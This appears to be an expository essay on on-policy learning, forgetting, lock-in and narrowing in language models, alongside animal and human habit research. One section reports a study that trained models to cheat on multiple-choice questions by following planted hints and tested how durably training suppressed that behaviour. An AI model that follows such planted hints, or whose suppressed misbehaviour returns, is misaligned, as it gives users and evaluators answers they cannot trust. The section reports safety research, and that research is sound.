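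On-policy learning moves a model less, as a numerical example shows. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 10% of the time, both correct, and is wrong the other 30%. If training removes the wrong answers and shares out their probability in proportion, A ends up at 86% and B at 14%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this is the always-correct policy closest to the starting point. Its KL divergence, averaged over the new policy's answers, is 0.36. Training on a dataset in which the answer is always B would produce the same score with a divergence of 2.30. The ordinary softmax update would finish with somewhat more of A than 86%, for the same reason that the cat's biting declined relative to its clawing, but it would still finish nearby.

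GRPO also differs from SFT in that it penalises wrong answers as well as rewarding right ones. To test whether this explained the difference in forgetting, the researchers added two methods. One only rewarded the model's own correct answers, and the model forgot about as little as it did with GRPO. The other used both good and bad answers written in advance, and the model forgot about as much as it did with SFT. The difference in forgetting therefore depended on whether the model was learning from its own current behaviour.

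*Retaining by Doing* reaches the same conclusion about on-policy learning using a wider range of models and tasks. In its most lopsided comparison, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model learned an arithmetic puzzle. SFT raised its puzzle score by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points without lowering the average on other tasks.

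The two papers disagree about KL divergence. The correlation in *Retaining by Doing* is weaker, at 0.52, which means that a straight line through the data would account for only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. In one pair of results, lower divergence came with more forgetting. A one-billion-parameter Llama model that learned general knowledge by imitating a larger model had a divergence of 48 and lost 29 points on other tasks. When the same model imitated its own correct answers instead, it had a divergence of 39 and lost 35 points.

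Under the simple theory, it is puzzling that self-imitation does so much harm, because a model's own correct answers are samples from the policy that Shenfeld and colleagues proved to be closest. Presumably the few stored samples for each question represent the whole policy poorly, and repeated training pulls the model towards their particular wordings. This explanation fits the finding that SFT caused little or no forgetting when the model wrote a fresh set of answers before each pass through the data.

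In a simulation in *Retaining by Doing*, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting once the new task was far enough from anything the learner already did. Neither paper fully explains why a large shift on one task should damage performance on another.

### Extinction and recovery

All these experiments measure forgetting as a lower score, so they can't show whether the knowledge is gone or just no longer expressed. Psychologists have studied that question in animals for a century. Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a signal for food and stopped when the signal came repeatedly without any, a procedure known as *extinction*. After a rest, the signal made them salivate again, though less than before. This *spontaneous recovery* suggests that extinction had not erased the learning, since nothing during the rest could have retaught the dogs the connection.

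Moving the animal can have a similar effect. In experiments from the 1970s, rats learned in one chamber that a tone meant an electric shock, and the experimenters then played the tone without shocks in a different chamber until the rats stopped reacting to it. Back in the original chamber, the rats feared the tone again. Psychologists call this *renewal*. Fear can also return after a few shocks without the tone, which is called *reinstatement*. People show the same pattern, which complicates the treatment of phobias. Someone who has lost a fear of spiders in a therapist's office may feel it again when they see a spider in the garden shed.

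The usual explanation is that extinction teaches the animal something new, roughly that the tone has lately been safe in this place, and leaves most of the original learning intact. Some of that learning is probably lost, since the recovered response is usually weaker. Skinner's hopping pigeon, which eventually walked instead, doesn't clearly fit this explanation. Its last round of extinction may have erased the hop, but competition from walking would have produced the same result.

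Habits may be especially hard to weaken because dopamine in one part of the brain barely dips when a reward is disappointing. Tsutsui-Kimura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons*, trained 22 mice to smell a mixture of two odours and go left or right for water, depending on which odour was stronger. They varied the amount of water and recorded dopamine activity in three regions of the striatum. In two regions, activity dipped when a mouse got less water than it expected. In the third, the dorsolateral striatum, which earlier studies of brain damage in animals had linked to habits, activity rose with a reward but barely dipped, even when the mouse got nothing.

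In policy gradient terms, reward minus baseline would rarely fall below zero in this region. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues propose that the missing dip could keep a learned action from weakening when its results are disappointing. They add that a merely acceptable outcome might keep strengthening the action. If so, the woman's habit would persist through many empty screens.

This is still a proposal. The experiment recorded dopamine during a task that required choices, and the dorsolateral striatum data came from only six mice. It did not test whether the missing dip makes any habit last longer. Animals eventually give up even well-practised responses when the reward stops for good. If the proposal is right, dips in other regions or competition from other behaviours would have to explain this.

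### Whether training removes a behaviour from a language model

An older test for hidden learning dates from the 1880s, when Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and found that he relearned them faster than he had first learned them. He called the difference *savings*.

*Lost but not erased* (2026) applies the idea to speech models whose training resembles the language history of a child adopted abroad. The models learned German first, then switched to another language and lost their German. When the researchers retrained them on German, they learned it faster than control models that had started with English. The researchers also swapped layers between a model that had started with German and one that had not. The advantage shrank most when they swapped the earliest layers, which process sound before the level of phonemes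 (the units that distinguish one word from another), so much of the trace of German was probably in those layers.

Any capable model can learn to misbehave from examples of misbehaviour, so if a trained-out behaviour returns after retraining on such examples, the model may have learned it again. The return is evidence that the behaviour survived only if a control model that never had it takes longer to acquire it, or if the new training contained nothing that could have taught it.

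Another approach is to look inside the model. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar in which several expressions could stand for the same symbol, like synonyms. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only half of the expressions. The models quickly stopped writing the deleted expressions, whose share of the output fell from about half to nearly zero, but they could still read them. When a deleted expression appeared earlier in a text, a model represented it internally in much the same way as its permitted synonyms and predicted what came next almost as well as possible. This ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

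The two losses seem to have different causes. A model stops using the deleted expressions because the training text no longer contains them, and halving the learning rate (the step size of each update) roughly doubles the time this takes. The later loss of understanding comes from an accumulation of small random changes to the parameters, and halving the learning rate makes it take about four times as long. Weight decay makes that loss happen sooner, while a pull towards the original parameters delays or prevents it. This resembles overwriting, except that the damage comes from noise rather than from learning a particular new skill. Luo and colleagues saw a similar sequence in a model that learned from bilingual text and then trained on only one of the languages.

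Larger models provide plenty of evidence that training can hide knowledge without removing it. Developers sometimes use *unlearning* methods to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as private records. According to *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), after many of these methods, a little fine-tuning on unrelated data can quickly bring the knowledge back. Sometimes storing the model's parameters at a lower precision is enough to restore it. Rounding numbers cannot teach a model facts, so in those cases the model must still have contained the facts. But the paper also distinguishes these reversible losses from irreversible ones.

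Bad behaviour can also return. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen option E. They measured how often the hint changed a correct answer to the planted wrong one. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the rate rose from 26% before this training to 70% after it. SFT on honest answers to hinted questions then cut the rate to 6%, and GRPO reduced it by about as much.

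A model's cheating rate can fall because the model has lost the ability to answer correctly. One method trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, directly against its own cheating examples and brought the rate down to 0.6%. The model then answered fewer than 1% of the hinted questions correctly, so the training had mostly broken its ability to answer them.

To test whether the improvement would last, He and colleagues trained the repaired models further, either on the original cheating examples or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. They report that SFT often left the behaviour shallowly suppressed and easy to reactivate. To explain this, they draw on earlier work showing that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. On-policy learning can only reward or penalise what the model does, so a model that reliably begins well gets almost no practice at recovering from a bad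 beginning.

They therefore made the model start partway through its old bad answers and rewarded it for getting back on course. With this method, the behaviour returned least in most of their tests. The method helped most clearly with harmful answers to all sorts of questions, where SFT had no single trigger to target. The hint, by contrast, was a trigger that SFT could target directly, and on Qwen3-4B plain SFT held up better than the new method against heavy retraining on the cheating examples.

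## How past behaviour narrows later learning

In on-policy learning, a learner trains on its own behaviour and finds out only about the things it does. Its policy determines which actions it takes, and the results of those actions change the policy, so early results affect which results it can see later. Someone who always picks up their phone while the kettle is on, for example, gets no new evidence about what it would be like to look out of the window instead. By contrast, when a network learns to recognise handwritten digits from a fixed dataset, the thousandth image is the same whatever the network learned from the first 999.

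This loop can end in *lock-in*, where the learner tries the alternatives so rarely that it stops learning about them. It may lock in on a good action or a bad one, and luck in the first few attempts can determine which.

### An unlucky start

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 2, action B always gives a reward of 1, and a learner starts out equally likely to choose either. The learner uses the natural policy gradient with a step size of 0.5 and no baseline. This method divides each change by the probability of the action drawn. Both rewards are positive, so whichever action the learner draws becomes more likely. If it draws B first, B's logit rises by 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1, and the probability of B rises from 50% to 73%. Drawing B a second time raises it to 84%, and a third time to 91%.

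The ordinary policy gradient also strengthens B after each draw, but by less and less:

| Draws of B in a row | Chance of A next, natural gradient | Chance of A next, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 38% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.27% | 9.4% |
| 20 | 0.002% | 4.9% |

The probability that the learner never tries A is the product of its probabilities of choosing B at each step. For the natural gradient, this is 0.50 × 0.73 × 0.84 × 0.91 × …, which converges to about 0.24 because the factors approach 1 quickly. About one such learner in four therefore always chooses B, the worse action.

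This happens even though the average update is correct. The natural gradient shifts the difference between the two logits towards A by an average of 0.5 per draw, whatever the current probabilities. But as B becomes more likely, that average depends increasingly on very large, very rare updates. After ten draws of B, a single draw of A would raise A's logit by about 365 and make A almost certain. The chance of that draw is only one in 365, and it falls by nearly 40% with each further draw of B.

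Chung and colleagues ran an equivalent problem 100 times at each of three step sizes. They used rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of −1, which is equivalent to rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline. After 200 steps, 5% of the runs at the smallest step size had settled on the worse action, compared with 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

A learner that follows the ordinary gradient escapes this trap, given enough draws. After 100 draws of B in a row, it still has about a 1% chance of drawing A, and after 1,000, about 0.1%. The chance shrinks like 1/t, where t is the number of draws, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the learner is certain to try A eventually.

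Recovery can take a long time, however. If every update equalled its average, a learner that gave A a 1% chance would need about 110 draws to return to even odds, and one that gave it a one-in-a-million chance would need about a million. In their experiments, Chung and colleagues found that the ordinary gradient could also stay stuck near the worse action, even though they proved that it eventually escapes.

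### How fast a learner commits

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this contrast into a general measure. They imagine giving an algorithm the same action a at every step, whatever its policy would have chosen, and ask how quickly the probability of everything else shrinks. The *committal rate* of the algorithm on that action is

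κ(a) = the largest k for which t^k × (1 − π_t(a)) stays bounded as t grows

When an agent keeps taking the same action, its committal rate is the supremum of all k for which the chance of doing anything else after t updates falls at least as fast as 1/t^k. The ordinary policy gradient has a committal rate of 1, which means that this chance falls about as fast as 1/t. Under the natural gradient without a baseline, the chance falls exponentially, which is faster than any power of 1/t, so the committal rate is infinite.

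Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm can be sure of reaching the best action only if its committal rate on every worse action is 1 or less. If the chance of trying other actions falls faster than that, its sum over all future steps is finite, and there is some probability that the learner never tries them. A low committal rate is not enough, since an algorithm that never updates has a rate of zero and learns nothing.

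An algorithm with no outside information about which action is best will commit about as readily to a bad action as to the best one. Mei and colleagues show that such an algorithm can either be certain to reach the best action, but no faster than 1/t, or sometimes converge faster, but with a real chance of failure. Their proofs assume that rewards are positive and that each action always gives the same reward. How much of this holds for noisy rewards is an open question. They suggest that the trade-off explains a common problem in reinforcement learning, where the same program succeeds or fails depending on its random starting point. If so, running several copies and keeping the best is a sound remedy. If one run in four fails, five independent runs will all fail about once in a thousand times. This takes five times the computing, and an animal or a person can't do it because they get only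 one run.

Subtracting a baseline from each reward is a less demanding remedy. In the two-action example, a baseline equal to the learner's current average reward starts at 1.5. Drawing B now gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so B becomes less likely, and a learner that happens to start with B moves towards A. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that with this baseline the natural gradient reaches the best action with certainty. The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive. Once a learner mostly takes one action, its average reward is close to the reward for that action, so further successes hardly strengthen it. This differs from the usual justification for baselines, which is that they make the updates less noisy. Here the variance of the updates has no upper limit with or without a baseline.

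The guarantee holds only if the learner knows its true average reward. When rewards are noisy, convergence slows to a rate of 1/t, and the proof also sets the step size using the true gap between an action's reward and that average, which no real learner knows.

A baseline can also be too high. If it exceeds the best reward, every action becomes less likely after the learner tries it, and the policy keeps changing without settling. Chung and colleagues saw both problems in a simulated building of four rooms, where an agent could stop at nearby goals worth 0.3 or 0.6 or cross to a far room for a goal worth 1. With the lowest baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal in the time allowed. With higher baselines, it tried different routes for longer and earned more reward, but never quite settled on the best route.

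### The hot stove effect

The learner in these examples overcommits to what it has been doing, but it can also be wrong about what it has given up. Mark Twain remarked that once a cat has sat on a hot stove lid, it will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), the organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March took the name *hot stove effect* from this remark.

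Suppose a woman moves to a town with two restaurants. At the first, every evening is worth 5 to her. The second has an erratic cook, so an evening there is worth 10 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 5.5. She happens to start with the correct estimate for the second restaurant. She always goes wherever her estimate is higher, and after each visit she moves her estimate halfway towards what the evening was worth.

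| Visit to the second restaurant | Evening worth | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first | – | 5.50 |
| First | 10 | 7.75 |
| Second | 1 | 4.38 |

Her estimate is now 4.38, which is below 5, so she goes to the first restaurant from then on and never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate. Any bad evening would make her stop going to the other restaurant unless it came right after at least three good ones. A bad evening without that run before it will eventually happen, so a learner who follows this rule is certain to end up at the restaurant that is worse on average.

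She compares only averages and has no preference for safety, though anyone watching her would probably conclude that she does. The bias arises because she discovers her mistake if she overrates the second restaurant, since she goes back, but not if she underrates it, since she stays away. A friend who ate there every night and told her about it would correct the bias, because the next good report would raise her estimate to 7.19.

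Denrell and March argued that the same process biases people against new activities, which often go badly at first and improve with practice. They also noted that slower learning reduces the bias. If she moved her estimate only a tenth of the way toward each new experience, one bad first evening would leave it at 5.05 and she would go back. But she would also be slower to abandon a restaurant that really was bad.

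An apparent preference can thus result from bad luck, so inferring an agent's values from its choices is risky when those choices also determined what it learned.

### Narrowing in language models

A language model in on-policy training is in the same loop, with answers in place of restaurants. Researchers usually look for narrowing with *Pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while Pass@256 or higher also counts solutions it rarely reaches.

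Gai and colleagues compared a model before and after GRPO. With one attempt per problem, the trained model was 9.5 percentage points ahead, and with 128 attempts it was 10.3 points ahead. At 2,048 attempts its lead had shrunk to 0.7 points, and at 8,192 the untrained model was ahead by 3.8 points. Training seems to have increased the chance of successes that were already common while reducing the chance of some rare ones.

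Training with a KL penalty keeps the ratios between the correct answers it rewards, so a rare correct answer can get rarer only if the trainer's samples miss it. In the earlier example, two correct answers have a 30% and a 1% chance of appearing. Suppose all other answers are wrong and training multiplies the weight of every rewarded answer by ten. If the samples include both correct answers, their chances rise to 79% and 2.6%. If the samples miss the rare one, it gets no reward, like a wrong answer, and falls to 0.27%. Its chance of appearing in the next group of eight samples then drops from about 8% to about 2%.

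Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the objective itself. They show that, for any two outcomes i and j,

rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i × (r_i − average reward) − p_j × (r_j − average reward)

This is again the average update of the ordinary policy gradient, under which the cat's biting became less likely relative to its clawing. When two outcomes bring the same reward and both beat the average, the more likely one becomes even more likely relative to the other. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable, even with perfect exploration.

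They argue that the ratio grows exponentially, but this requires the gap between the two terms to stay constant or grow. As wrong answers disappear, the average reward approaches the reward for a correct answer, and both terms shrink towards zero. In the cat's case, the ratio of clawing to biting would still rise without limit, but more and more slowly. They also say the equation holds whatever the KL penalty, but it describes only the reward's effect, which a penalty can counteract.

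Their experiments do show that the pull can be strong in practice. In one, an agent trained with GRPO crossed a grid to either of two destinations with equal rewards, with 35 routes leading to the first and only seven to the second. The agent found both early in training. Despite a bonus for keeping its choices varied, by the end it nearly always went to the first, which was easier to reach but no more rewarding.

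Sinha and colleagues' remedy is to divide each reward by the outcome's share of the group. If six of eight answers reach one correct conclusion and two reach another, the first kind earns 1.33 and the second 4. They tested this on puzzles with a known list of valid solutions, counting how many of the solutions turned up in a model's answers:

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
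| Possible causes behind a set of experiments | 16% | 44% |
| 3D shapes that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical rules that fit a set of observations | 10% | 61% |

These are large gains, but Sinha and colleagues do not report how many solutions the models found before training, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from preventing narrowing. The method also needs more than a few samples per question. With groups of four, recovery on the first puzzle was about 18%, barely better than plain GRPO.

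Rescaling has a more basic drawback when one outcome is really better than another, because it leads the learner to choose outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the example where A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the learner would choose A only two-thirds of the time and get an average reward of 1.67 instead of 2. That may be a good trade-off for someone looking for candidate drugs, but a poor one for someone who wants a single right answer.

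### Training past the point of improvement

How long training continues also matters. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 mathematics problems, going through the set 20 times with eight attempts at each problem per pass. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but success on separate test problems stayed at around 72%. Over the same period, on two harder benchmarks, the share of problems solved in a single attempt (Pass@1) rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (Pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

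Their explanation is that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256, so more training on that problem cannot expand what the model can solve. The training still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already favours. By the end, the model solved 64% of the training problems in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16%, so most of the training was going on problems it had already mastered.

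Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make new problems solvable even when Pass@k falls, though some researchers have taken falling scores as evidence that it teaches a model nothing new. Of the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, some became solvable, mostly early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average will still fail all 256 in 37% of such tests. Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, in which training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised Pass@256 above the original model's score on both benchmarks, even though this training only penalized wrong answers.

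One remedy is to stop training early. With one training method, stopping after five passes instead of 20 raised Pass@256 on a benchmark of science and mathematics questions from 77.9% to 79.4%, but lowered Pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%. Chen and colleagues' method gives most weight to problems the model has not yet solved and skips those it usually solves. On a standard mathematics test, it scored 96.6% on Pass@256, against 93.0% for GRPO. Its Pass@1 score was lower, at 75.6% against 77.5%, so a user who asks once and takes the first answer would be better off with GRPO.

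### Which stage narrows a model

In at least one family of models, Olmo 3, reinforcement learning is not the main reason the finished models give such similar answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied this family in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* Olmo 3's developers had released its training data and a copy of the model after each stage of training. The researchers collected 16 answers to every prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

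The *Think* line learned to reason from 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The *Instruct* line continued from the first stage of Think, with 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. *RL-Zero* went straight from the original model to reinforcement learning. The changes below are percentages of the original model's diversity:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
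|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety through imitation, before it had learned anything from its own behaviour, so the on-policy loop cannot have caused that loss. The loss still limits the loop, because later stages can reward only what the narrowed model still produces. Karouzos and colleagues link the size of the drop to the two-teacher dataset. This is plausible, but the lines also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

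RL-Zero's 93% needs some caution, since these models may have kept their variety partly because training had changed them so little. They solved between 49% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the original model and 93% for Think. Reinforcement learning could also narrow a model sharply on a particular task, as it did on the same problems when it removed 37% of the original diversity from the Instruct line.

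Some of the lost variety had no value, because a model that stops making many different mistakes also gives less varied answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. In a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained, so most of it was real narrowing. In a set of short programming tasks, only 38% remained. On story writing, Think and Instruct lost 63% of their variety, but a judging model rated their stories above the original model's more than 97% of the time.

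A measurement of this kind compares answers to the same prompt, so it can miss variety between prompts. Suppose a model tries algebra half the time and geometry half the time on every problem. If training teaches it to use whichever method works better on each problem, it may still use both equally often overall. Its answers to any one problem have become uniform, but few people would call that a loss, because it now matches its method to the problem. Training doesn't always have this effect, however. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on human preferences reduced variety both within and across prompts.

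The Instruct line also suggests that narrowing can be partly reversed. It started from the Think model after that model's steepest loss of variety, and training on broader examples restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. In contrast, stopping the finished Think model from reasoning before it replied left the variety of its answers about the same and made them less accurate.

### Keeping the alternatives in play

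The most direct way to prevent lock-in is to not let the current policy alone decide which actions the learner tries. Chung and colleagues prove that the natural gradient reaches the best action with any bounded baseline, provided that a separate policy chooses the actions and keeps trying all of them often enough. The learner corrects for the difference between the two policies. The chance of trying each action can shrink over time, but only more slowly than 1/√t.

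With this approach, the learner sometimes takes actions that its evidence suggests are worse. If it picks at random 5% of the time in the two-action example, it takes B on one draw in 40 and earns 1.975 on average instead of 2. Such choices do little harm in a simulation, but they can do much more when a doctor is choosing treatments or an agent has access to a bank account. The correction can also make the updates noisier while the policy is still undecided.

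The usual way to widen the range of a language model's training data is to add answers that someone else wrote, but this brings back the forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues saw with outside examples. On-policy learning samples from the model's existing behaviour, which protects that behaviour but can also cause the model to miss alternatives.

Another option is an *entropy bonus*, an extra reward for keeping the policy spread out. It treats wrong answers just as kindly as right ones. Gai and colleagues measured its effect on Pass@8 in four kinds of problem and found that it helped only where there were many correct solutions to find:

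| Problem type | Average number of correct solutions | Effect of the bonus on Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Number puzzles, easier version | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Number puzzles, full version | 15.7 | +3.4% |

A KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting behaviour, including its mistakes. In Gai and colleagues' analysis, a penalty of weight β lets training multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most e^(1/β). With β at 0.5, a model that starts with 10% of its answers right can reach only 45%. With β at 0.1, it can get nearly everything right and, in theory, still keep its correct answers in their original proportions. In practice, sampling interferes with this. Sinha and colleagues' GRPO models were trained on the puzzles with a KL penalty and still found only 10% to 32% of the valid solutions.

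Gai and colleagues propose a method that increases the reward for a correct answer when that answer is unlikely, and increases the penalty for a wrong answer when it is unlikely. In the comparison that ran to 8,192 attempts, this method beat the original model by 12.7 points at one attempt and by 1.6 points at 8,192, where plain GRPO did worse than the original. The method may avoid much of the usual trade-off between reliability and variety, at least on the arithmetic and mathematics problems they tried, with models of up to eight billion parameters. It still cannot reward a correct answer that the model never produces.

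## How repetition and choice change habits, tastes and honesty in people

A learner in lock-in keeps repeating an action because it no longer gathers evidence about the alternatives. Repetition may also directly make a person more inclined to do something again, whatever comes of it. Many people believe this about washing hands, buying one brand of beer and telling lies, and psychologists have tested it in all these areas. There is less evidence for it in people than the popular belief would suggest, and one famous result came from a measure that shows a change even when nobody has changed.

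### Testing whether a behaviour is a habit

Watching a rat press a lever does not reveal whether it presses because it wants the food or because the lever is there. The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised the *outcome-devaluation test* to find out. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) set out its steps in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
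2. Away from the lever, the experimenters spoil the pellets for the rat. They either let it eat its fill or make it feel sick after eating some.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenters count its presses.

In the last step, pressing the lever must deliver no pellets. If pellets still arrived, the rat could press, dislike them and learn to stop, which would be ordinary learning from punishment. Without pellets, the rat will press less only if it already knows that pressing brings them and takes into account that it no longer wants any.

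Rats moderately trained to press a lever for food press less once they no longer want the food. Adams found that after much longer training they kept pressing for food they no longer wanted, and this persistence defines a habit. The usual explanation is that each reward also strengthens a direct link between the situation and the response. This link carries no information about the outcome, so making the food unappealing cannot weaken it, and with enough repetition the link comes to control the behaviour.

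### Looking for the same effect in people

When de Wit and colleagues wrote their paper, only one published experiment had shown that longer training makes people's behaviour more habitual. In that experiment, published in 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two different snacks, some for one day and others for three. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing for it.

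De Wit and colleagues tried five times to make a response harder to stop by having people practise it more, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to prevent electric shocks to their left or right wrist. Some practised each response twice and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. Responses on that side fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% on the side still connected. The students with more practice were not significantly worse at stopping.

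A second version used unpleasant noises and 4, 48 or 96 repetitions. People with 48 repetitions adjusted somewhat less well than those with four, a possible sign of habit. But people with 96 repetitions did no worse than those with four, though a real effect of repetition should have been at least as large in that group.

The third experiment put people under time pressure. Forty-three participants learned which of two keys earned a coin for each symbol. They saw some symbols 160 times over three days and others 32 times on the last day. The experimenters then announced a stock market crash, after which some coins would subtract points instead of adding them. People did not make more mistaken presses for the symbols they had practised more. The last two experiments used Tricomi's task and did not reproduce her result.

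Each failure alone is weak evidence. In the shock experiment, the data favoured "no effect of training" over "some effect" by a factor of only 1.77. The amount of practice was also small by everyday standards. Someone who checks their phone every five minutes for 16 waking hours checks it 192 times a day, which is more often than participants in the coin task responded to any one symbol in three days.

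Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) gave people far more practice, and used a different test, in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. Instead of spoiling the reward, they changed what produced it. A *contingency* is the difference that an action makes to the chance of a reward:

ΔP = P(reward, given the action) − P(reward, given no action)

During training, pressing a key in any one-second window brought coins with a probability of 0.6, and not pressing brought none, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test, pressing still brought coins with a probability of 0.6, but not pressing brought them with a probability of 0.9, so ΔP was −0.3. Over a two-minute block, someone who pressed in every window would win about 72 times, compared with about 108 times for someone who never pressed.

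Fifty students trained on one symbol for 24 blocks and on another for six. They pressed in about 90% of windows, or roughly 2,600 times for the first symbol and 630 times for the second. In the test, they pressed in 38% of windows for the first symbol and 36% for the second. These data were about seven times as likely if the extra training made no difference as if it did. Two further experiments also found no effect.

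This test is easier to pass than the rats' test because the students kept getting rewards. A student could start by pressing out of habit, notice that waiting worked better, and stop. A habit that stopped within the first 20 seconds would hardly show in an average over the whole block. The students also varied widely in how well they noticed the change, which would have made a small effect harder to find.

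### When people still want the reward

Two other teams repeated Tricomi's experiment, one at several sites and the other in a brain scanner, as in the original. Neither found an effect of training length. But when they sorted participants by behavior, they found that most people in both the one-day and three-day groups had not cut down on pressing for the snack they were supposedly tired of. Both teams suggested that the task produced habits so readily that one day of training was enough.

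Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that these people had no habit and still wanted the snack. A participant who is full knows they won't have to eat their winnings on the spot, and may want the food for later. Others may think a higher total counts as doing well, or may press because it is less dull than doing nothing. In all these cases the pressing serves a purpose, so it is not a habit, even though it looks like one in the test.

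They therefore repeated the experiment with money. After one or three days of training, one of the two rewards became a loss. Most of the 107 students now stopped pressing for it, and the length of training again made no difference. Those who continued tended to be students for whom the devaluation had worked less well, and some had misunderstood the instructions. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies and found the same relationship.

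They had not planned that reanalysis in advance, and they had wrongly predicted that there would be no separate group of people who kept pressing. But their explanation covers both the old results and the new one, whereas it is hard to see why a task that creates habits in a day would mostly stop doing so when it pays in money. It would also be odd for an animal to form full-strength habits in one day, because they would fix its behaviour in situations that might soon change.

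The same difficulty applies to the woman by the kettle. She expects no message, but the phone may still relieve her boredom, and picking it up is then a sensible way to get what she wants. Her checking would clearly be a habit only if she kept doing it when it gave her nothing she wanted.

People may also have habits that they can usually hold back. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had to answer very quickly gave a practised response that was now wrong, but answered correctly when they had more time. The habit would be masked, as packing material masks the fragility of a glass. On this view, the laboratory tests fail to detect habits because they give people time to think.

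Testing people under time pressure has not settled whether repetition strengthens habits, though. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022) gave people 600 milliseconds to decide whether to collect an ice cream from a passing vehicle. The ice creams worth collecting changed between rounds. In the test, people made more errors when an ice cream's value differed from its value in training, so their earlier responses were interfering with their choices. But they did not make more of these errors for vehicles they had seen three times as often.

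People rated the responses they had practised more as more automatic, although they could adjust them just as well as the less practised ones. In a second experiment, though, people who gave higher ratings also made more slips. The ratings may have reflected differences between people better than they reflected the effect of practice.

A failure to stop can come from weak planning as well as from a strong habit. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do badly on devaluation tests, and researchers have sometimes taken this as a sign that they form habits too readily. De Wit and colleagues think their own results count against this reading. If the amount of practice hardly affects scores on these tests, poor scores more likely reflect trouble acting on one's goals.

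### Habits outside the laboratory

Studies of everyday behaviour last weeks or months rather than days. Lally and colleagues (2010) followed people who were trying to take up a new behaviour. *Time to Form a Habit*, a review, reports that they found stronger habits for drinking water than for exercise or for eating fruit and vegetables. It also reports that people form stronger habits when they choose the behaviour themselves. Health researchers usually measure habits by asking people how automatic a behaviour feels, but Watson and colleagues' results show that these ratings can rise without the behaviour becoming less flexible.

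In *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?*, Buyalskaya and colleagues (2023) used over 12 million records of gym attendance and over 40 million of handwashing by hospital staff, rather than self-reports. For each person, a program learned which features of the situation, such as the day of the week, best predicted the behaviour. They treated a habit as formed once the behaviour's predictability had roughly levelled off. On average, this took about six months for gym attendance and a few weeks for handwashing, according to the Chen Institute's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits*.

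The researchers estimated that handwashing takes a few weeks to become a habit, counting from the day hospital staff began wearing electronic badges that recorded their handwashing. But hospital staff have usually been washing their hands for years, and Buyalskaya acknowledges, on Caltech's page about the study, that some may already have had the habit. The estimate may therefore partly reflect how long people take to get used to being monitored.

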